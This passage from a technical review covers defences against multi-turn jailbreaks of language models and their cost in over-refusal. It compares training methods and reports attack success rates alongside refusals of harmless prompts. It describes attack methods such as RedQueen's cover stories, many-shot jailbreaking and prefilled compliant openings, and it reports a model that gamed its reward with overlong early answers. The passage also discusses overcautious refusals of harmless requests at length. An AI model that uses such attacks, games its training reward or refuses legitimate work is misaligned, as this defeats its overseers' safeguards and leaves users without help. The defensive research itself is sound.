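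The claim about earlier intervention is also untested, because attack success rate measures whether an attack failed, not at which turn. The developers show one example of a rewritten early reply, but it illustrates the training data rather than the tuned model's behaviour. Comparing the two tuned models' replies at each turn of the same attacks would show whether latent-risk training changes the early replies.

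### Rewarding every turn

Ma and colleagues ran a different experiment on whether to train on earlier turns. Their defence normally rewards only the last reply. In one variant, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they spread the reward over all the model's replies in the conversation and kept everything else the same.

The variant that spreads the reward was less safe than the standard version and had the lowest over-refusal of the variants compared. According to the paper, this is because spreading the reward weakens the model's decision about whether to refuse and pushes it towards complying with everything.

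The reason is probably that most early messages deserve an answer. Suppose the model answers the first four turns of an attack and refuses the fifth. If the reward is split evenly across turns, four-fifths of the credit for stopping the attack goes to helpful replies. In harmless conversations, which were half of the training data, all the credit goes to helpful replies. Training therefore rewards the model much more for complying than for refusing at the end.

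This result doesn't contradict the TRACE experiment, because the two methods treat early turns differently. Ma and colleagues gave every early reply a share of the final reward, whether or not it had contributed to the attack. TRACE picks out the replies that an attack needed, about one for every two conversations, and supplies a better version of each. A model can learn what to change by comparing the two versions, which it can't do from a share of the final reward.

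The experiment shows that training on early turns can change over-refusal considerably, and that a fall in over-refusal is not necessarily an improvement. If TRACE's latent-risk pairs did make the model refuse less, the developers would still have to show that it hadn't simply become more compliant with harmful requests. The nearly equal attack success rates suggest it hadn't, at least for the three attacks they used.

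The weight given to each turn in training also matters for models that read images. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) compares several ways of weighting the turns of a conversation. Concentrating on the least safe turn reduced ASR substantially, but it balanced helpfulness and safety less well than the paper's own method, which weights turns by the variance in their safety. The comparison varies only the weighting, so it avoids the problem of unequal data, but it doesn't separate latent-risk turns from other early turns.

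### A comparison with equal amounts of data

To find out what latent-risk turns contribute, researchers could train several models on the same number of pairs, with the same settings, and vary only the kind of pair. The existing TRACE data would be enough for most of this. With 4,777 pairs in each set and the original proportions, the sets could look like this:

| Training set | Direct-harm pairs | Other pairs | Chosen reply in the other pairs |
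|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-harm only | 4,777 | None | – |
| Latent-risk, answered | 3,248 | 1,529 latent-risk turns | Helpful, with limits |
| Non-critical, answered | 3,248 | 1,529 early turns that the attack did not need | Helpful, with limits |
| Latent-risk, refused | 3,248 | 1,529 latent-risk turns | Refusal |

The second and third sets differ only in whether the attack depended on the early turns. If the model trained on latent-risk turns resists attacks better, the choice of turns matters. If both models do equally well, and both refuse fewer harmless requests than the model trained on direct-harm pairs alone, the benefit comes from the helpful replies in the data. In that case, developers could skip identifying which turns an attack needs.

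The last set shows whether it is worth writing helpful replies to latent-risk turns. Refusing those turns might stop more attacks, since the attacker would never get the intermediate information, but it would probably make the model refuse more ordinary questions.

When the total number of pairs is fixed, adding one kind means removing another. A fifth model, trained on the 3,248 direct-harm pairs alone, would show how much protection the removed pairs had provided. If it is about as safe as the model trained on all 4,777, direct-harm pairs beyond the first 3,248 add little safety, and the other sets become easier to compare.

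The tests would have to be larger than the original ones. To detect a three-point difference in ASR four times out of five, starting from about 9.6%, researchers would need roughly 1,300 attacks on each model if they treated the results as independent. Detecting a true difference of 0.63 points would take more than 30,000 attacks on each model, and few developers would care about a difference that small. Researchers would also need to train several models on each dataset, because two runs on identical data might differ by more than the two TRACE models did.

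To measure over-refusal, researchers could run harmless conversations that start like attacks, count the refusals at each turn and check how much of the requested information the model still provides. In the detective novel example, the latent-risk model should still tell the book club where everyone was on the night of the murder, without adding an unrequested spoiler warning.

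## Which controls reduce over-refusal, and what do they give up?

Helpful replies to latent-risk turns might reduce over-refusal, but nobody has measured whether they do. Researchers have tested several other controls: mixing ordinary chat into the safety data, adding boundary-safe prompts or harmless prompts framed like attacks, and changing the replies models learn to give to harmful requests. Training meant to reduce over-refusal can also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

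### Ordinary chat

Developers add retain data so that a model keeps its useful behaviour, and the most common kind is ordinary chat. Ren and colleagues mixed two ordinary conversations with every SafeMTData dialogue, and Lu and colleagues kept that ratio for SFT and DPO. Ma and colleagues used a one-to-one ratio.

Mixing ordinary chat into the safety data did not prevent over-refusal at either ratio tested. SFT with two parts ordinary chat to one part safety data raised Llama-3-8B's refusals on XSTest by about 20 points, and SFT with equal parts raised Llama-3.1-8B's by 4 points. Refusals rose less with the smaller share of ordinary chat, so other differences between the experiments, such as the training settings, probably mattered more than the ratio.

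*Refuse without Refusal* trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. With conventional refusals in the safety examples, the trained model fully answered only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It started as a base model, so the ordinary instructions were also its only chat training.

Ma and colleagues varied the ratio of harmful to harmless dialogues, using their own defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger share of harmful dialogues made the model more resistant to human-written attacks, but greatly increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of its answers. A larger share of harmless dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly. Resistance to automated attacks was near its maximum at every ratio. They kept equal parts harmful and harmless dialogues.

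The training method may explain why extra harmless dialogues did so little. It samples 16 replies to each conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 replies to an ordinary message comply, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from the reward. If the model complied with a boundary-safe prompt in 10 of 16 tries, each compliant reply would score 0.375 above the average and each refusal 0.625 below it, so training would push towards compliance. An ordinary message has this effect only if the model sometimes refuses it, which is rare.

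SFT and DPO don't compare replies within a group like this, so ordinary chat might help them more. It may also reduce capability somewhat, as it possibly did for Ren and colleagues' model.

### Boundary-safe prompts

Boundary-safe prompts give the model practice where it is most likely to refuse wrongly. Lu and colleagues sampled theirs from OR-Bench's full pool, filtered them to avoid overlap with its test set, and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Chat several times, adding one kind of data at each step. They used circuit breaking, which also keeps the model's internal representations of the retain data close to their original state.

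| Training data | ActorAttack ASR (%) | RedQueen ASR (%) | Crescendo ASR (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | OKTest refusals (%) | OR-Bench refusals (%) | PHTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Single harmful requests | 63.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| The same, plus multi-turn attacks | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
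| The same, plus boundary-safe prompts | 15.5 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 |

Tuning on multi-turn attacks made the model much safer but raised its refusals on OR-Bench from 6.7% to 34.0%. Adding boundary-safe prompts cut those refusals to 6.3% and left ActorAttack's success rate unchanged. The other two attacks succeeded slightly more often, though the increases could be due to chance. With or without these prompts, the tuned model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval stayed within a point of the untuned model's.

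On OR-Bench, the control removed almost all of the over-refusal while giving up almost nothing. It did much less on the hand-written tests. The model refused six fewer of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and about seven more of the 300 in OKTest, and both changes could be due to chance. On PHTest, refusals fell from 43.7% to 25.0%, which is still more than four times the original rate.

This is probably because the training prompts and the OR-Bench test prompts have the same origin. Filtering out overlapping prompts keeps the model from memorising the test, but both sets still share the style of the language models that wrote them. The model can learn that alarming prompts in this style are harmless without getting better at judging alarming prompts in general. PHTest is also synthetic but comes from a different pipeline, which would explain why results on it improved by an intermediate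 amount.

The number of boundary-safe prompts may also matter. For X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues chose 500 for Llama, 200 for Mistral and 100 for Qwen. If they used the same numbers in this experiment, the results correspond to the number of prompts. The last two columns show how much of the tuned model's increase in refusals over the untuned model disappeared when they added these prompts.

| Model | Boundary-safe prompts | Increase removed on OR-Bench | Increase removed on XSTest |
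|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 500 | 87% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 84% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 86% | 17% |

A hundred prompts were apparently enough for OR-Bench, while results on XSTest kept improving with more. This is weak evidence because the three models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a developer who tests only on OR-Bench would stop adding prompts too early.

Adding more boundary-safe prompts can weaken the defence. When Lu and colleagues varied the number of these prompts up to 500, over-refusal generally fell as the number grew, but the attack success rate (ASR) tended to rise. With 500 prompts and without the extra loss term that X-Boundary uses, training hardly reduced ASR. They conclude that adjusting the amount of boundary-safe data cannot balance over-refusal and ASR.

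That conclusion doesn't fit all of their results. On Llama, for which they chose 500 prompts, ActorAttack succeeded 15.0% of the time with the boundary-safe data and 16.5% without it. Either the experiment on the number of prompts used a different model, or the Llama comparison used fewer than 500.

Mistral showed the clearest loss of safety. Adding boundary-safe prompts to its training data raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, slightly above the 28.0% reached after training on single harmful requests alone. This cancelled all the protection against RedQueen that the multi-turn data had provided, although the success rates of the other two attacks barely changed. RedQueen may have benefited because its cover stories claim a legitimate purpose, and boundary-safe examples teach a model to answer alarming questions that have one. However, Llama showed no such effect.

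Nobody in these comparisons added boundary-safe prompts to DPO. The natural way to do it would be to pair each prompt with a helpful answer as the chosen reply and a refusal as the rejected one. Training on these pairs would directly make refusals less likely, so it might reduce over-refusal more than retain data does in circuit breaking, but it might also weaken the defence more.

### Harmless prompts framed like attacks

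A harmless prompt can also resemble a jailbreak in form, for example by putting an innocent question inside a long role-play. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) found that training on attacks made two Llama models refuse most such prompts, and that adding examples of these prompts to the training data reversed part of the increase in refusals.

They started with 5,000 single-turn attack prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 replies to each from the model to be tuned. They kept the prompts that drew both harmful and harmless replies, about 2,400 for each model. They scored each prompt's difficulty by its share of harmful replies and used one of the model's own harmless replies as the answer for SFT. They trained one version of each model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half.

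For the mixed versions, they alternated the same attack prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts framed like attacks. The answers to the harmless prompts were also the model's own, chosen from replies in which it had not refused. The last column below gives the random-refusal baseline described earlier, calculated from refusals of the attack-framed harmless prompts.

| Model | Training | ASR (%) | Refusals, attack-framed harmless prompts (%) | Refusals, plain harmless prompts (%) | ASR from random refusals (%) |
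|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Hardest attacks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Random attacks | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hardest attacks, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Random attacks, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hardest attacks | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 | 2.3 |
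| Llama-3.2-3B | Random attacks | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hardest attacks, mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random attacks, mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 | 11.2 |

When trained without the harmless prompts, the 8B model refused about four in five harmless prompts that looked like attacks, and its low attack success rate was almost exactly what random refusals would have produced. It had learned little beyond recognising the form of an attack. As a control, training on the same number of plain harmless prompts alone raised refusals of attack-framed prompts by only 10 points, so most of the increase came from the attack data.

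On the 8B model, mixing cut refusals of harmless prompts to 49.0% or 30.0%, depending on the version, and the attack success rate (ASR) was about a quarter to a third lower than random refusals would give. The model had therefore become somewhat better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. On the 3B model, the versions trained only on attacks already had an ASR about half of what random refusals would give. The mixed versions improved on random refusals by a similar proportion or less, so mixing mostly exchanged safety for fewer refusals.

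Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of safety as a modest 2 to 6 points of ASR. But mixed training had no visible benefit for the 8B model on the attack prompts in WildGuardMix, where ASR was 3.2% before any training and 2.9% or 4.4% afterward. The 8B versions trained only on attacks had an ASR below 1% on the same prompts. The paper is therefore wrong to say that the mixed models remain well below the untuned ones on all three of its attack tests.

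Even after mixing, both models refused about three times as many plain harmless prompts as before. Adding some plain prompts to the mixture might fix this, but nobody tried all three kinds together. Gupta and colleagues also did not test capability.

Their prompts are all single-turn. The equivalent for multi-turn training would be a conversation that follows the steps of an attack but ends harmlessly, like the earlier example about the character with the funniest lines. Ma and colleagues' UltraChat dialogues resemble the attacks in length and form, but they don't lead towards anything risky.

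Over-refusal can fall when a model trains on attacks, as it did in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). Ackerman and Panickssery tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an attack that fills a long prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, so that the model continues the pattern. Their roughly 4,000 training examples mixed attacks that end in good replies, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles laid out like the attacks.

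Tuning nearly eliminated successful attacks. On one set of harmful questions, the share of appropriate replies to the longest attacks rose from 56% to 98%. The tuned model also refused significantly fewer of 200 boundary-safe prompts from OR-Bench, while its refusals of 200 harmful prompts did not fall.

The training replies may explain this unusual result. Some attacks tried to make the model insult the user rather than answer a harmful question, and the right reply to those was a polite answer. These were probably more than half of the attacks, judging by the published numbers of examples. The model therefore saw many prompts that looked like attacks but deserved an answer, like Gupta and colleagues' harmless prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test this explanation. Their attack is also easier to recognise than most multi-turn jailbreaks, because the bad behaviour is already visible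 in the prompt.

The tuning may have made ordinary replies slightly worse. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within the margin of error. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies in ordinary conversations, it chose the untuned model's 53% of the time and the tuned model's 22%. GPT-4's choices were similar. The tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, so style may explain these results. The tuned model showed no loss on a test of learning new tasks from examples in the prompt, but the experiment included no standard test of knowledge, arithmetic or code.

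### Changing what a refusal looks like

Developers can also keep the same prompts in the safety data and change the replies. A typical refusal in this data has two parts, a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and an explanation of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* separates their effects by training models on the same 256 harmful requests with differently edited replies. The figures below are shares of prompts answered. Partial and overcautious replies to the harmless prompts do not count as answered, and the last four columns cover direct harmful requests.

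| Reply in the safety data | XSTest, Llama (%) | XSTest, Mistral (%) | AdvBench, Llama (%) | AdvBench, Mistral (%) | MaliciousInstruct, Llama (%) | MaliciousInstruct, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39 | 49 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 56 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 75 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
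| Explanation that names the request | 80 | 83 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 71%. The share rose to 80% when the explanation named the requested action, for example "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". The gains on Mistral were similar.

A fixed opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal, even if it contains no refusal. The model can easily learn to associate the opening with alarming words. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts. With 15 differently worded refusal sentences instead of one, it answered 55%.

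A further experiment tested this link by using the stock refusal only in replies to training requests that contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". The model then answered fewer harmless prompts containing that word than it did when trained on explanations alone, with drops of 6 to 24 points across five words. The largest drop, for "money", overstates the effect of the chosen word, because 18 of the 24 points also appeared when a different word was chosen.

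*Refuse without Refusal* describes the safety compromises as rare, which is fair for Llama but understates them for Mistral. With explanations that named the request, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 prompts, but an increase from zero to eight is still unlikely to be chance. On four jailbreak tests, explanations alone did no worse on average than explanations with a stock refusal.

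Capability did not change consistently. Without the stock sentence, MMLU accuracy was almost six points lower on Llama and more than four points higher on Mistral. Both differences are far too large to be sampling error, but their opposite directions suggest variation between training runs or in answer format. Average scores over six tests differed by less than a point.

These experiments used SFT on single requests. RED QUEEN GUARD's chosen replies resemble the replies that performed best in those experiments, but nobody has measured whether training on them reduces over-refusal in conversations.

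### Safe completion

OpenAI made a larger change with safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 and described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, then answer or decline. Safe-completion training rewards the most helpful reply that stays within the safety policy. If a user asks about a dangerous chemical, the model might explain the hazards and safe storage but leave out instructions for misuse. OpenAI reported that this made its models safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

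The closest comparison for multi-turn attacks is between two versions of Ma and colleagues' defence. In one, the model can only comply or refuse, while in the other it can also redirect the user to something safe.

| Model | Options | Safe replies (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | XSB refusals (%) | Capability (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Comply or refuse | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 66.8 | 5.86 |
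| Llama-3.1-8B | Comply, refuse or redirect | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 65.8 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Comply or refuse | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 7.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | Comply, refuse or redirect | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 64.7 | 6.96 |

With the third option, Qwen refused 24 fewer XSTest prompts and 48 fewer XSB prompts, but its ASR rose from 6.6% to 12.4%. Llama showed no clear improvement in over-refusal. The comparison can't isolate the effect of redirection because the two versions also had different rewards. A simple rule checked the decision in the two-option version, while a judge model scored the whole reply in the three-option version. Ma and colleagues say they don't know why the two models responded so differently.

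A redirection can also be an over-refusal. If a user asks how to remove a bloodstain and the model suggests talking to a counsellor, the user still has no answer. Evaluations of safe completion therefore also need checklists like those of Zheng and colleagues.

### Recovery after the user explains

A wrong refusal does less damage if the model helps once the user explains a harmless purpose. CarryOnBench measures coverage, the share of the information a harmless user needs that the model has provided. Zheng and colleagues also tested conversations where the user states the purpose in the first message and conversations where the user never explains it. The table gives their results for five of the 14 models. The last column shows the share of conversations in which a judge rated at least one reply harmful, first counting only the opening reply and then counting every reply in conversations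 with an explanation.

| Model | Coverage, first reply (%) | Coverage, purpose stated at once (%) | Coverage, never explained (%) | Coverage, explained later (%) | Harmful conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 7.9 → 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 42.8 | 65.4 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 57.4 | 18.1 → 51.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 52.5 | 5.6 → 28.9 |
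| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 → 65.0 |

All 14 models recovered to some extent. Thirteen provided more information over a conversation with an explanation than in a single reply to a message that stated the purpose, partly because several replies can cover more than one can. Comparing conversations with and without an explanation avoids this problem, and in that comparison the explanation added 17 to 37 points of coverage.

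Harmful replies also became more common, by 4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56 points for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because longer conversations have more replies. The average harm score for Qwen3-Next-80B's worst reply rose from 1.5 to 3.9 on the five-point scale when the user explained, but it also reached 3.3 when the user never explained.

Conversations that began with a complete refusal ended with about the same level of harm as those that began with a helpful reply.

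Multi-turn defences are difficult because an attacker can give a false explanation, as in RedQueen's cover stories, and the model can't verify it. The safest way to recover is to provide information that would be acceptable whether or not the explanation is true, which is also the aim of safe completion. Nobody has run CarryOnBench on a model before and after training against such attacks, so the effect of that training on recovery is unknown.

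How well a model recovers from a wrong refusal also depends on how the user responds. When users explained their purpose, coverage was 16.4 points above the model's average. Asking again with the purpose included had a similar benefit, but the increase in harm was more than twice as large. When users objected without giving new information, coverage was 7.1 points below average, and the replies were no safer.

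## Why do these costs arise, and can a different training objective avoid them?

The controls in the previous section change the training data. Three groups have looked for causes inside the model and designed new training objectives to address them. Lu and colleagues attribute the costs to the similarity between a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. Ma and colleagues start from evidence that whether a model refuses is settled within its first few words. Li and colleagues try to limit how far safety tuning moves the model's weights. Their results are better evidence that the methods work than that the explanations are right.

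### Overlapping representations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the text's representation at that layer. Similar texts usually have similar representations. A question about what methamphetamine does to the body shares a topic and some vocabulary with a request for help making the drug, so their representations are probably close. Both texts also pass through the same weights, so changing the weights to alter one representation will usually alter the other.

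SFT, DPO, gradient ascent and circuit breaking all change how the model handles harmful content, but none has a loss term that keeps nearby harmless content separate. Lu and colleagues argue that this causes over-refusal, because the tuned model then treats some harmless prompts near the boundary as harmful.

Their evidence for the overlap itself is mostly visual. They plotted representations from the tenth layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with t-SNE, which arranges points from a high-dimensional space in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. After each of the four kinds of training, some boundary-safe points lay among the harmful ones. But t-SNE distorts larger distances, and the plots show only one layer of one model. The mixing could also be a result of over-refusal, since a model that had learned to refuse both kinds of prompt for some other reason might well come to represent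 them alike.

X-Boundary, their method, extends circuit breaking with a loss that pulls the two groups apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{s}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\cos(R_\theta(x^r),R_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^b))\big)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{e}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\cos(R_\theta(x^h),R_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^h))\big)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{r}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert R_\theta(x)-R_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\rVert_2\big]$$

- $R_\theta$ is a text's representation in the model in training, and $R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its representation in a frozen copy of the original.
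- $x^h$ is a harmful question with a harmful answer, and $x^r$ a harmful question with a refusal.
- $x^b$ is a boundary-safe question with a helpful answer.
- $x$ is any text in the retain data, which includes ordinary chat, boundary-safe answers and refusals.
- $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two representations. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

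The erase loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ starts at 1, because the two models are identical before training. It reaches 0 once the harmful text's representation is at right angles to its original direction, where the model can presumably no longer use it to continue the harmful answer. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ grows with any change to text representations that should stay the same. Circuit breaking already uses both losses.

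The separate loss $\mathcal{L}_s$, which is new, turns the representations of refusals away from those of boundary-safe answers. Lu and colleagues use refusals instead of harmful answers because the other two losses together already move most harmful representations towards refusals.

The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training. On Llama, the weight on the erase and separate losses falls from 10 to 4 over 180 steps, while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to 6. Training therefore disrupts harmful content first and later puts more emphasis on preserving everything else.

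Lu and colleagues tested the separate loss by training each model with and without it on the same data, including the boundary-safe prompts. Each cell gives the rate without the loss, then with it.

| Model | XSTest refusals (%) | OKTest refusals (%) | OR-Bench refusals (%) | PHTest refusals (%) | ActorAttack ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.0 → 8.4 | 18.0 → 14.0 | 11.7 → 8.0 | 35.3 → 28.7 | 15.0 → 16.5 |
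| Mistral-7B | 35.6 → 19.2 | 25.7 → 23.3 | 12.7 → 10.3 | 38.7 → 26.3 | 13.5 → 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.0 → 10.4 | 28.3 → 16.7 | 6.3 → 5.3 | 25.0 → 15.0 | 15.5 → 17.5 |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, while the small rises in ActorAttack's success rate could be due to chance. On Qwen, the separate loss also reduced refusals on the two hand-written tests, XSTest and OKTest, where adding boundary-safe prompts had almost no effect.

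This is much better evidence than the plots, because only the loss changed, but it still doesn't show that overlap caused the over-refusal. Lu and colleagues also measured angles between average representations, and found that the separate loss moved boundary-safe answers further from refusals, as intended, but also kept them closer to their own original direction. Over-refusal may have fallen because of the greater separation, or simply because training had disturbed the boundary-safe answers less.

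The experiment also provides little evidence about capability, because circuit breaking hardly lowered the models' scores on knowledge, arithmetic and code even without the separate loss. Overlap between harmful and boundary-safe prompts wouldn't obviously explain why SFT makes a model worse at arithmetic.

### X-Boundary in other groups' tests

In its developers' tests on Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary protected against ActorAttack as well as circuit breaking did and caused far fewer refusals of harmless prompts. On average across the four tests, the model refused 14.8% of these prompts after X-Boundary and 34.8% after circuit breaking, compared with 9.4% before any tuning. Other groups got weaker results.

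In Ma and colleagues' comparison, X-Boundary protected Llama-3.1-8B best on average among the competing methods, but the model replied safely to only 52.0% of the human-written MHJ attacks, slightly fewer than after SFT. The judges also disagreed strongly about X-Boundary on the AdvBench conversations, where GPT-5-mini rated 97.9% of the model's replies safe and Qwen3Guard only 36.8%. Qwen3Guard rated 98.4% of replies safe for one version of Ma and colleagues' own defence, so it was not strict with every defence.

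X-Boundary at first had no effect on Qwen3-8B because of the scale of its retain loss. In the formulas above, the erase and separate losses are cosines, which never exceed 1, but the retain loss is a distance, which grows with the length of the representations. Ma and colleagues measured a typical length of 182 in Qwen3-8B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. The same relative change therefore added about 18 times as much to the retain loss on Qwen, which overwhelmed the erase loss. After they rescaled the retain loss, the model was safer, but still much less safe than with DPO. A better adaptation might have helped more, but a developer can't assume the published settings will work on a new model.

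Li and colleagues got the worst results for X-Boundary. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B with it, the mean success rate of seven multi-turn attacks was 60.9%, compared with 59.9% for the untuned model. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.7 points, the largest drop among the methods they compared. But they trained every method on just 400 single-turn pairs, so the test is weak evidence of how well X-Boundary works with multi-turn data. The MMLU drop does show that X-Boundary can reduce capability, which its developers' results did not suggest.

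### Safety decided in the first few words

Comparisons of the token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their base models show that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a finding Ma and colleagues rely on. An attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply can therefore defeat the training by supplying a compliant opening.

This could explain why capability scores often change so little, because training that mostly alters how replies open would leave the model's knowledge unchanged. It might also contribute to over-refusal, because alarming words could trigger a refusal at the first token, before the model has written anything about what the user wants. *Refuse without Refusal* found that stock openings cause much of the over-refusal after SFT, which fits this account.

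Others have tried to extend safety training to later parts of the reply. Ma and colleagues instead have the model state a decision before it replies. They use a system prompt to make the model write one line about the user's intent and whether helping could cause real harm, a second line with its decision, and then the reply. In the detective novel example, the first line might note that the user is narrowing down the suspects, the second would be a decision to refuse, and the reply would decline to say whose account the later chapters contradict.

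In the simpler version, the decision is either to comply or to refuse. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward for the last turn:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell=g \text{ and the reply is not empty}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's decision and $g$ is the correct one, which is to refuse in conversations built from harmful goals and to comply in ordinary chat. The developers know where each conversation came from, so they don't need a judge model. Without the condition on the reply, the model could earn the reward by deciding correctly and then writing nothing. Each reply also has a length limit, because the model had exploited the reward by writing such long answers to the easy early turns that it had no room left for the last one.

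Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision to test whether it controls the reply. They took the final turns of 104 attacks, replaced the model's first two lines with standard ones ending in a chosen decision, and let the model write only the reply. An untrained model with the same system prompt gave only safe replies when the inserted decision was to refuse, but its safety fell sharply when the decision was to comply. Since only those lines had changed, the decision must influence what follows.

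The trained models mostly stayed safe even when forced to comply. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decisions, and safety no longer depended entirely on the opening. Another test forced a refusal and then inserted the start of a real harmful answer. A few inserted tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted short insertions and became gradually less safe as the insertions grew longer, but the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version.

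They also retrained Llama with parts of the method removed. Removing the decision had the worst effect. Safety fell on every set of attacks, and on the human-written ones it fell below that of the original model, even though the model still assessed the user's intent and received the same kind of reward. Removing the assessment had a much smaller effect on safety but increased over-refusal, so assessing intent apparently helped the model judge which requests to refuse.

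Even the complete method increased over-refusal considerably. The table separates the effect of the system prompt from that of training for the version with two possible decisions.

| Model | Test | Original refusals (%) | With the system prompt (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 10.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSB | 30.0 | 33.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | XSTest | 7.2 | 14.8 | 26.4 |
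| Qwen3-8B | XSB | 15.6 | 37.9 | 56.8 |

On Llama, almost all of the increase came from training. On Qwen, the instruction to assess and decide alone caused about half of the increase on XSB, before any training, so asking a model to look for harmful intent can evidently make it find more of it.

An explicit decision makes the model's judgement visible, but the reward does not improve that judgement on difficult cases. The training conversations were either attacks or everyday chat, so the model was never rewarded for complying with a harmless request that looks alarming. In another variant, Ma and colleagues trained only the tokens up to the decision, not the reply. Over-refusal rose moderately further and answer quality did not change, which suggests that much of the over-refusal arises in the decision.

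Researchers could test this directly by taking harmless prompts that the trained model refuses, overwriting its decision to refuse with a decision to comply, and seeing whether it then answers. Ma and colleagues overwrote decisions only in attacks.

### Losses that act on whole replies

A further explanation concerns the loss function and how it changes the weights. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so DPO acts on every token of both replies. For one pair, training moves the model in the direction

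$$\beta\,c\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)}}$$

where $\nabla$ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The factor $c$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start of training. With $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.38 once the difference $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ reaches 5, and 0.007 once it reaches 50.

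DPO applies the same factor to both replies, so it almost stops reinforcing the refusal once the harmful answer has become unlikely enough. Zhao and colleagues criticise this weakness. They also point out that DPO does not directly penalise replies outside the pair, so training can accidentally make some of them more likely.

Li and colleagues add that lowering the probability of a whole reply also penalises its harmless parts. For example, a harmful answer about a drug might begin with two accurate sentences about the drug's medical uses. DPO makes those sentences less likely along with the dangerous instructions, and the model may become less likely to write similar sentences for a nurse.

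DOOR, the method of Zhao and colleagues, trains the two replies separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_l)\Big]$$

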